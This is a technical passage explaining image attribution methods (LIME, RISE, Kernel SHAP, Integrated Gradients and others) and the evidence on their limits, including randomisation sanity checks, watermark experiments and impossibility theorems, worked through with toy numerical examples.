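LIME hides many parts at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph x into superpixels.
2. Draw a random list z′ with a 1 or a 0 for each superpixel. Make an image z that keeps the superpixels marked 1 and greys out those marked 0.
3. Run the classifier on z and record its output f(z) for the class.
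4. Give this sample a weight that is larger the closer z is to x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Fit a linear model g that predicts the outputs from the lists, using only a few superpixels.
7. Read off the model's coefficients. A positive coefficient means that showing the superpixel tends to raise the output.

In symbols, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

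The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the *locality kernel*. D is a distance between images, and the kernel's width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is infinite if g has more than K non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise. Searching every set of K superpixels would take too long, so the program selects K superpixels with *Lasso*, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

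Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME with K = 10 on a photograph that the Inception network classified as "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, although the guitar was acoustic. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation of this network took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

The toy photograph has two features to hide, so there are only four possible samples.

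| Animal | Snow | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | 1.1 |
| Hidden | Shown | 0.5 |
| Shown | Hidden | −0.9 |
| Hidden | Hidden | −1.5 |

The linear model −1.5 + 0.6z₁ + 2.0z₂, where z₁ stands for the animal and z₂ for the snow, fits all four exactly, so the LIME coefficients are (0.6, 2.0) whatever the kernel. Unlike the plain gradient, LIME removes all the snow, so it avoids saturation. If the snow lies in three patches, LIME without the kernel gives each patch a coefficient of 0.7, because some samples hide two or three patches together.

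### How local LIME's samples are

The software most people use differs from this description. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that, by default, the software hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, fills it with its own average colour instead of grey, and draws 1,000 samples. It uses *ridge regression*, which shrinks all coefficients slightly, instead of limiting their number. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

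The default kernel depends only on the share t of superpixels that the sample hides:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25.

Photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had about 60 superpixels on average. If the program hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, about 99% of samples have between 20 and 40 hidden, with weights from 0.76 down to 0.24, and almost none have fewer than ten hidden. The coefficients therefore mostly show what a superpixel contributes to a half-hidden photograph, which makes them less local than LIME's name suggests. The procedure in the original paper varies how many superpixels it hides, so it produces more samples close to the photograph.

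LIME can miss a feature like snow when it fills hidden superpixels with their average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui show that an important superpixel can get a coefficient near zero when the fill looks much like what it replaces. The average colour of a smooth patch of snow is white, so the "hidden" patch still looks like snow.

Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for classifiers whose output changes smoothly, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed over each superpixel. They compared the top five superpixels from each method by dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, but 0.35 for the large InceptionV3 network on ordinary photographs, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. Integrated Gradients took 20 gradient calculations and LIME took 1,000 runs of the classifier,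 so someone who has access to gradients and only wants a rough map can get one with much less computation from Integrated Gradients.

### RISE

*RISE* avoids superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the photograph by random masks that darken parts of it to black. For each mask, the program fills a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would need far more samples and could produce adversarial patterns. The score of pixel λ is

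S(λ) = (1 / (N·E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i)·M_i(λ),

where I is the photograph, M_i is the i-th of N masks, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the in-between values created by enlarging the grid, the score is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel visible.

This average doesn't measure a feature's contribution, because a feature with no effect need not score zero. If RISE hid the toy photograph's two features at random, the animal would score 0.1, the average of 1.1 and −0.9, and the snow would score 0.8. A third feature with no effect would score −0.2, the average of all four logits. Only the differences between scores matter, so a map that colours every positive score would be misleading. Subtracting the overall average from each score and doubling the result gives 0.6 for the animal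 and 2.0 for the snow, the same as LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for LIME with a very wide kernel has exactly this form.

Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training data. They also report that RISE scored better than LIME and occlusion when they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the class probability fell. But RISE used 8,000 masks for this network while LIME used 1,000 samples, and the test removes pixels the same way RISE does. Even with that many masks, some RISE maps were noisy.

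### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a classifier's output among its features, and call the result *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Imagine starting with every feature hidden and showing them one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it appears, averaged over every possible order:

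φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In the toy photograph, showing the snow raises the logit by 2.0 whether the snow is shown before or after the animal, so the snow's Shapley value is 2.0.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

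- *Local accuracy*: the scores and a constant add up to the output for the intact photograph.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is already absent gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency*: if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

With 50 superpixels there are more than 10¹⁵ sets to try, so a program has to sample. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* fits a linear model as LIME does, but replaces LIME's kernel with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a sample that shows k of the M features, the weight is

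(M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are shown, which forces the linear model to match those two outputs exactly. The table compares the two kernels for a photograph with ten superpixels. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Superpixels hidden | LIME's default weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
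|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

These guarantees don't specify what it means to hide a feature. In theory, SHAP averages the output over plausible values of the missing features. This is hard to compute, so programs usually assume that features are independent or fill in an average value. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) note that methods satisfying the same properties can explain the same prediction differently. They also found that a Shapley-based method for neural networks didn't always outperform the method it builds on, which takes less computation.

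| Method | What it hides | Meaning of a score | Guarantee | Animal, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square at a time | Drop in output | Exact for that one edit | 0.6, 2.0 |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | Coefficient of a linear approximation | Settles down with enough samples | 0.6, 2.0 |
| RISE | Random smooth areas | Average output when the pixel is visible | Settles down with enough masks | 0.1, 0.8 |
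| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features | Average contribution over all orders | Scores add up to the total change in output | 0.6, 2.0 |

### Features that only work together

In the toy photograph, hiding one feature has the same effect whether or not the other is visible. Consider instead a classifier whose output is

g = 2·z₁·z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are each 1 if a feature is visible and 0 if it is hidden. It responds only when both are visible, as a classifier might that needs both the head and the body of an animal. Removing either feature alone lowers the output from 2 to 0. The two drops add up to 4, although there was only an output of 2 to lose.

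Shapley values split the 2 equally. Whichever feature appears first adds 0 and the other adds 2, so each gets an average of 1. LIME without the kernel also gives the coefficients (1, 1), with an intercept of −0.5. But its linear model is wrong by 0.5 on all four samples. It predicts 1.5 instead of 2 for the intact photograph, so LIME lacks local accuracy.

The default kernel changes LIME's result by giving the sample with both features hidden a weight of only 0.0003. That sample barely affects the linear model, which can then fit the other three almost perfectly. The coefficients become approximately (2, 2), with an intercept of −2, so they now match the effect of removing each feature alone. Both results are reasonable, but a user who sees only the coloured superpixels won't know which one the kernel produced.

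Two features can also get equal scores whether the classifier needs both of them or only one. Suppose a classifier outputs 2 if it finds at least one of two hospital tags, and 0 otherwise. For an image with both tags, the Shapley values are again (1, 1), as are the unweighted LIME coefficients, but removing one tag doesn't change the output. An auditor who wants to know how a particular edit would affect the output therefore has to test it directly.

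### The wolf and husky study

The best-known evidence that LIME can reveal a spurious feature comes from a small study in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

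The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

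| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study's design doesn't rule out other causes. No control group looked at the photographs a second time without LIME, and some students may have reconsidered because they were asked the same questions again. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so we don't know whether LIME would also lower trust in a classifier that deserves it. Snow is also an easy feature for LIME, because it fills whole superpixels and people recognise it immediately. Almost half the students had suspected it before they saw any explanations.

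### Variation between runs

LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same photograph can highlight different superpixels. Later experiments contradict Ribeiro and colleagues' description of the method as fairly robust to this noise. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows two explanations of one image that differ noticeably even though each used 16,384 samples, about 16 times the default. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment on medical records rather than images, in which LIME explained the same prediction 100 times and selected five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied. *S-LIME* attributes this to the random samples and to Lasso, which makes selecting irrelevant features more likely.

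Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. However, the number of samples their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ for the default kernel. The number actually needed is probably far lower, but the proof doesn't show that 1,000 samples are enough.

A narrower kernel should make LIME more local, but it can also make its results vary more between runs. With ν = 0.05, a sample that hides half the superpixels gets a weight of about 0.00000004, so the result depends on the few samples that hide the fewest superpixels. *GLIME* addresses this by building the weights into the sampling, so the program draws more samples close to the photograph. Users of ordinary LIME can run it several times and disregard superpixels that don't keep appearing.

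### Dependence on the superpixels

LIME's explanations also depend on how the program divides the photograph into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui examined a simple detector that outputs 1 when it finds a complete shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). With five superpixels, each gets only about 0.06, even though removing any one of them would lower the output from 1 to 0. Their Shapley values would be 0.2 each. A tiny piece of the shape in a neighbouring superpixel is enough to halve the coefficient.

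LIME's default segmentation program, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared it with alternatives in a case study on tobacco plants. The alternatives led LIME to mark fewer irrelevant areas, and Compact-Watershed gave the best results. But Compact-Watershed makes small, even superpixels, and Schallner and colleagues expect it to do worse on large, uneven features. They also had too few training images, and the classifier may rely on areas that look irrelevant.

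*LIMEcraft* (2021) lists partly covered objects, noise and zebra stripes as further cases where automatic superpixels fail, and lets the user draw superpixels by hand. An auditor could then give a hospital tag its own superpixel, separate from the radiograph's dark background. Drawing by hand works well for testing a suspicion, but less well for finding a feature nobody has thought of. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) addresses the segmentation problem for images of documents.

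However the image is segmented, LIME can't identify a feature that has no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding one superpixel leaves the rest of the photograph sepia, so LIME's scores can't be used to tell that the tone matters.

### Unnatural masked images

A photograph with half its superpixels greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the grey shapes. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 such samples from 200 photographs. A ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom with a ragged outline. Covering part of a freight car in one photograph with a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out background superpixels instead, with the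 car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. A user could easily mistake the second drop for evidence that the classifier relies on the background.

This also adds to the variation between runs. If almost every sample has a probability near zero regardless of which superpixels it hides, the linear model has little to fit except noise. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out regions pushes predictions towards unrelated classes, and that the resulting LIME explanations were indistinguishable from random ones.

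For vision transformers, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* proposes deleting the tokens of a hidden region instead of filling the region, and finds that this greatly reduces the problem. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so the program must still fill the region with something.

### Replacing regions with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen instead used an inpainting model to fill the hidden regions with plausible content. They first checked how well this removes an object, using 1,000 photographs of birds. Another classifier still gave the correct class for 26.4% of the photographs when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was greyed out (partly because its outline remained visible), and 8.9% when it was replaced by inpainting.

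Agarwal and Nguyen then put the inpainting model into LIME to make LIME-G. On a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the probability often stayed high unless the inpainting model had replaced the dog's eye. Five runs of LIME-G all highlighted the eye, while five runs of ordinary LIME gave maps that looked random. Over 1,000 photographs, LIME-G's maps were also more consistent on average, although ordinary LIME was more consistent for many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. LIME-G was modestly more accurate when they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with an error of 26.55% compared with 28.05% for ordinary LIME.

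Inpainting can miss a classifier's reliance on the background. If LIME-G hides one patch of a snowfield, the inpainting model will probably fill it with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's output will hardly change, so the patch will get a score near zero even if the classifier relies heavily on snow. Hiding all the snow at once would help, but Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainting model was poor at filling in a whole background around an object. In images of birds, it added the birds' feathers and beaks to the background.

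When an inpainting model fills the regions LIME hides, each sample is a natural-looking edit of the photograph, and any sample that changes the classifier's answer is a counterfactual image. These counterfactuals are rarely small edits, because LIME chooses which regions to replace at random instead of searching for the smallest change. But LIME scores every region, whereas a counterfactual search may return a single edit. A program could also save the samples that changed the answer and show the user the one with the fewest replaced superpixels. The user could then see what replaced each region, which the scores don't show. For example, if a sample changed the answer from "wolf" to "husky" and the inpainting model had replaced snow with grass, the user could check whether it had also altered the animal.

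## Whether heat maps show what the model has learned

A program with no access to the classifier could outline the animal in a photograph, so a heat map that does the same can look right to most people without depending on the classifier. To test whether a map depends on the classifier, researchers change what the classifier has learned and check whether the map changes too.

### Randomising the network

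In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers. They worked through 17 blocks, starting with the layers nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. After each block, they recomputed the heat map of a photograph and compared it with the original.

They also shuffled the labels of two training sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks learned no general connection between a picture of a 0 and the label "0", so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

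Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the guided backpropagation map. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

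Multiplying by the input explains much of this. For example, four pixels from a picture of a digit might have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), with the first two in the black background and the last two in a white stroke. If the trained network's gradients are (0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6). A random network with gradients of (−0.3, 0.7, −0.5, 0.2) gives (0, 0, −0.5, 0.2). In absolute values, both maps highlight the stroke.

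The structure of a convolutional network also affects the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one convolutional filter followed by ReLU units. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too. The map therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a classifier, even when the network's weights are random.

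A method that fails these tests can't help an auditor find out what a network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would pass easily.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results also depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map of a trained network and an uninformative map of a random one may both outline it. The paper revised the test to use pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape.

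The maps now marked the object that determined the label, and they looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The other objection to guided backpropagation still applies, since it can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs.

A random network is also an extreme comparison. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) compared 30,000 trained networks that differed in settings such as activation function and weight initialisation. They measured how much each setting affected the networks' predictions and heat maps. To separate the two effects, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the maps to match and repeated the analysis. They studied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and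 Grad-CAM, and found that predictions influenced the maps less in the best-performing networks than in weaker ones. For some methods, the training settings affected the map much more than they affected the prediction.

Karimi and colleagues consider this far from ideal, but a map should depend on more than the prediction. For example, the two toy classifiers both labelled the same photograph "wolf", one mainly because of snow and the other mainly because of the animal, so correct maps of them would differ. If training settings alter which features a network relies on, they should alter its maps too. Karimi and colleagues also used tiny networks, with three layers and 4,970 parameters, and set negative scores to zero in their analysis.

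### Watermarks on cats and dogs

An auditor rarely needs to tell a trained network from a random one. The harder task is to tell a network that relies on a spurious feature from one that works properly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They used a translucent watermark, a pale logo with some text, which covered about 12% of the pixels and lay near the top of the picture. They made three versions of the dataset:

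- *Class-dependent*: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- *Balanced*: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- *Absent*: no photograph had it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the average *AUROC*, which is the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

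| Watermark in training | Tested on class-dependent | Tested on balanced | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

All three versions used the same test photographs, so only the watermarks can explain the fall from 0.92 to 0.79. The networks in the first row therefore relied on the watermark.

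Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heat maps with five attribution methods. Deconvolution is the backward pass of the deconvolutional network. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP scores with gradients. The other three were Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For each map, they took the absolute value of every score and computed the *relative importance of the watermark*,

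RIW = (average score of a pixel in the watermarked area) / (average score of a pixel in the whole image).

An RIW of 2 means that pixels in the watermarked area score twice as high as the average pixel. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the networks trained with the class-dependent watermark should have much higher values than the others. The table gives the averages for cats with the watermark. Its last row is for an edge detector, which uses no network.

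| Method | Class-dependent in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

For cats without the watermark, the five methods' averages ranged from 0.99 to 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out whenever it was present, whatever the network had learned. It stood out most for networks that had never seen it in training, so an auditor who treated a high score as a sign of a shortcut would wrongly suspect those networks first.

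Clark and colleagues summarised this with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. Across all three kinds of training, whether the test image contained the watermark accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether training had used the class-dependent or the balanced watermark accounted for only 2% or 3%.

The second figure makes the effect of training look smaller than it was, because the calculation included photographs without the watermark, which add a lot of variation that training couldn't explain. An estimate from the published means and standard errors, using only watermarked photographs, gives about 11% for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. The effect is real, and every method gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been class-dependent. But it helps only someone who can compare many maps from networks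 trained in different ways. An auditor usually has one network and can't tell whether an RIW of 1.8 is high or low for it.

### Brightness and the baseline

In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The photographs looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark's area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal, except in the networks trained without watermarks, which showed no visible shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

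The baseline probably explains the results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. Both methods include each pixel's distance from the baseline in its score, and their default baseline is an image of zeros, which is black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one. A pale watermark is far from black but close to white, so the maps partly show how much the watermark differs from an arbitrary reference colour.

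Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with a feature that has no location. They trained networks to separate animals from vehicles, using images in which half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were brighter. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. Most methods gave lightness values more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained. Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both bright and dark images, but only for the networks that had learned to use brightness, as an attribution method should.

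### How far the watermark result reaches

The most important limitation is that Clark and colleagues' measure uses absolute values. In the randomisation tests, the signs of Integrated Gradients scores changed almost immediately while the absolute values stayed similar. If the networks trained on the class-dependent watermark treated it as evidence for "dog", its pixels might have had mostly positive scores for that class, while their scores in the other networks might have been mixed. The measure can't detect such a difference. Many programs draw absolute values, though, so the result still applies to maps that people commonly see.

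Clark and colleagues tested small networks with three convolutional layers, on images of 128 by 128 pixels, and did not test vision transformers. They kept each method's default settings, reasoning that an auditor has no known correct answers to tune them against. They also left out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME. Those methods score images differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better.

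The high scores for networks that had never seen the watermark may also be correct. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark, so adding it changed their output. A pale logo over a cat's ears hides evidence and adds unfamiliar edges. By the causal definition, these networks rely on the watermark even though they never learned to associate it with a class. Clark and colleagues had each photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have measured the change in the logit for each pair. Comparing the maps with those changes would have tested more directly whether the scores were wrong.

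### Informative features and used features

Clark and colleagues ask whether heat maps mark *informative* features, those statistically associated with the label. A classifier can also rely on a *suppressor*, their term for a feature that has no association with the label but helps the classifier remove noise from an informative feature.

Suppose a watermark of brightness w covers part of an animal and part of the empty sky. The classifier has two measurements:

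x₁ = a + w (animal evidence plus watermark)
x₂ = w (watermark over the sky)

The watermark is equally common in both classes, so x₂ alone gives no information about the label. But the best classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = a, which removes the watermark from the animal evidence. If a = 0.6 and w = 0.3, then x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.3 and the output is 0.6. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 0.9 and x₂ a score of −0.3, so a heat map marks the sky.

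Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the feature is the sky pixels or the whole watermark. If a tester changes x₂ and keeps x₁ fixed, the output changes, so the classifier relies on those sky pixels. If the tester removes the whole watermark, x₁ falls to 0.6 and x₂ to 0, and the output stays at 0.6, because the classifier uses the sky pixels to cancel the watermark's effect. A map of absolute scores doesn't show whether the classifier is cancelling the watermark or using it as a shortcut, so an auditor might retrain the network to ignore the sky, which would make the network worse.

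The networks trained on the balanced watermark may have done something similar. Their AUROC was 0.89 on all three test sets, which is consistent with either cancelling the watermark or ignoring it. Clark and colleagues expected cancelling to give the balanced networks a clearly higher RIW than networks trained without watermarks, but they found the opposite. Suppression therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern, though it may still account for some of the importance in the balanced networks.

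The opposite case also occurs, as with the network that ignored the colour of horizontal and vertical bars although colour was informative.

### The impossibility theorems

An auditor may not be able to answer their question even with a score computed exactly as intended. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

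Four hypothetical classifiers each add a contribution from snow to a contribution from the animal. The amount of snow, s, is 0.9 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Any complete and linear method must score the snow as its contribution at s = 0.9 minus its contribution at s = 0.

| Contribution of snow to the logit | Score for snow | Effect of slightly more snow | Effect of removing all snow |
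|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 2.0 at s = 0.5, then stays level | 2.0 | None | Falls by 2.0 |
| Rises steadily, reaching 2.0 at s = 0.9 | 2.0 | Rises | Falls by 2.0 |
| Rises to 2.4 at s = 0.6, then falls, reaching 2.0 at s = 0.9 | 2.0 | Falls | Falls by 2.0 |
| Rises to 1.8 at s = 0.45, then falls, reaching 0 at s = 0.9 | 0 | Falls | None |

The first three classifiers have the same score but respond differently to a little more snow. The fourth has a score of zero although its output is highly sensitive to snow. So a positive score doesn't mean that more of a feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

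The general theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves near the image, such as "snow has no effect" and "snow has some effect". *Sensitivity* is the probability that the user detects an effect when there is one, and *specificity* is the probability that the user correctly reports none. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the description. For any rule based only on the scores,

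specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem requires a type of model that can represent functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table, as ordinary ReLU networks can. It also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image usually does.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. To go beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues examined simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

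They also ran experiments on trained networks. To measure how a feature affected the output, they made 20 copies of each example that differed only in that feature and recorded the network's output for each copy. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The image test was harsh, though, because it treated single pixels as features. Changing one pixel has a tiny effect on most networks, but an auditor testing whether a network relies on a hospital tag would change all of the tag's hundreds of pixels together.

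### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems don't cover every question. The score in the table correctly gives the effect of removing all the snow, because removing it takes the photograph to the baseline. This holds for any model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, but not necessarily when features interact. If a model is known to be linear, the scores also determine how it responds to small changes.

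Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can reliably distinguish a feature with almost no effect from one with a clear effect. Complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients, can still fail at this because they depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. This result favours the plain gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients is usually preferred.

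The recommended solution is to state the question precisely and run the model many times. If a model is suspected of relying on a hospital tag, an auditor could vary the tag's brightness and position and record the output each time. A heat map could still suggest what to test.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to check heat maps is to build a task in which the relevant part of each image is known. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and trained classifiers to name the shape. Every class had the same selection of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. The researchers concluded that a correct map should mark only the shape.

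They used these maps to examine the scores that researchers rely on when no right answer is available. One common score, *Average Drop*, measures how far the class probability falls when the parts of an image that a map doesn't highlight are dimmed. A smaller fall counts as better. But a map that highlights every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. A map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two also scored well. Of the scores they compared, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answers.

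*ROAD* replaces pixels with a blend of their surroundings, starting with the highest-scoring pixels in one run and the lowest-scoring in another. If the map is correct, the class probability should fall much faster in the first run. ROAD was better at detecting uninformative maps, which received low scores, but its results depend only on the order of the pixels' scores, not their size.

The known answers, however, depend on the assumption that the background isn't informative. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore count any score on the background as an error, but a network may use it. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a classifier has to respond to what is inside the outline, and an empty circle has only background inside it. A map that marked this area could correctly show what the classifier relies on and still lose points.

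A stricter test would use a network built so that part of the picture cannot affect a class's logit. If the logit has no connection to the right half, for example, any score a heat map gives the right half is a mistake, whatever the training data contained. A tester could also use feature visualisation to synthesise a small patch that strongly raises the "wolf" logit, paste it into a photograph, confirm its effect by removing it, and check whether a heat map marks it.

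Clark and colleagues' results suggest that such a test needs a control. They warn that conspicuous artificial features, such as lesions added to medical scans, can make attribution methods look better than they are. The tester should therefore also paste in an equally conspicuous patch that has no effect on the logit. If a method marks both patches, it is only detecting what is conspicuous.

### Maps for classes that are not in the picture

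A program can compute a heat map for any class, even one that isn't in the photograph. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues studied this in models that combine images and text, including CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026). When they asked for a map of "sheep" in a photograph of a horse and a dog, several methods highlighted the animals anyway.

Their explanation starts from the lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that represent words in these models. Related words have similar embeddings. If A is a class in the picture, B is an absent class and the map depends linearly on the word's embedding, then

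map for B = cos θ × (map for A) + remainder,

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never below 0.09. With the average value, the map for an absent class contains 59% of the map for the class that is present, plus a remainder that may cancel some of it.

Bilgiç and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the object's outline in 4,276 photographs by dividing the area shared by the map and the object by the total area they covered together. The overlap averaged 48.2% across nine combinations of method and model when the program used the correct class name, and 40.1% when it used the name of an absent class. The location of a bright area is therefore rather weak evidence of whether the class is present.

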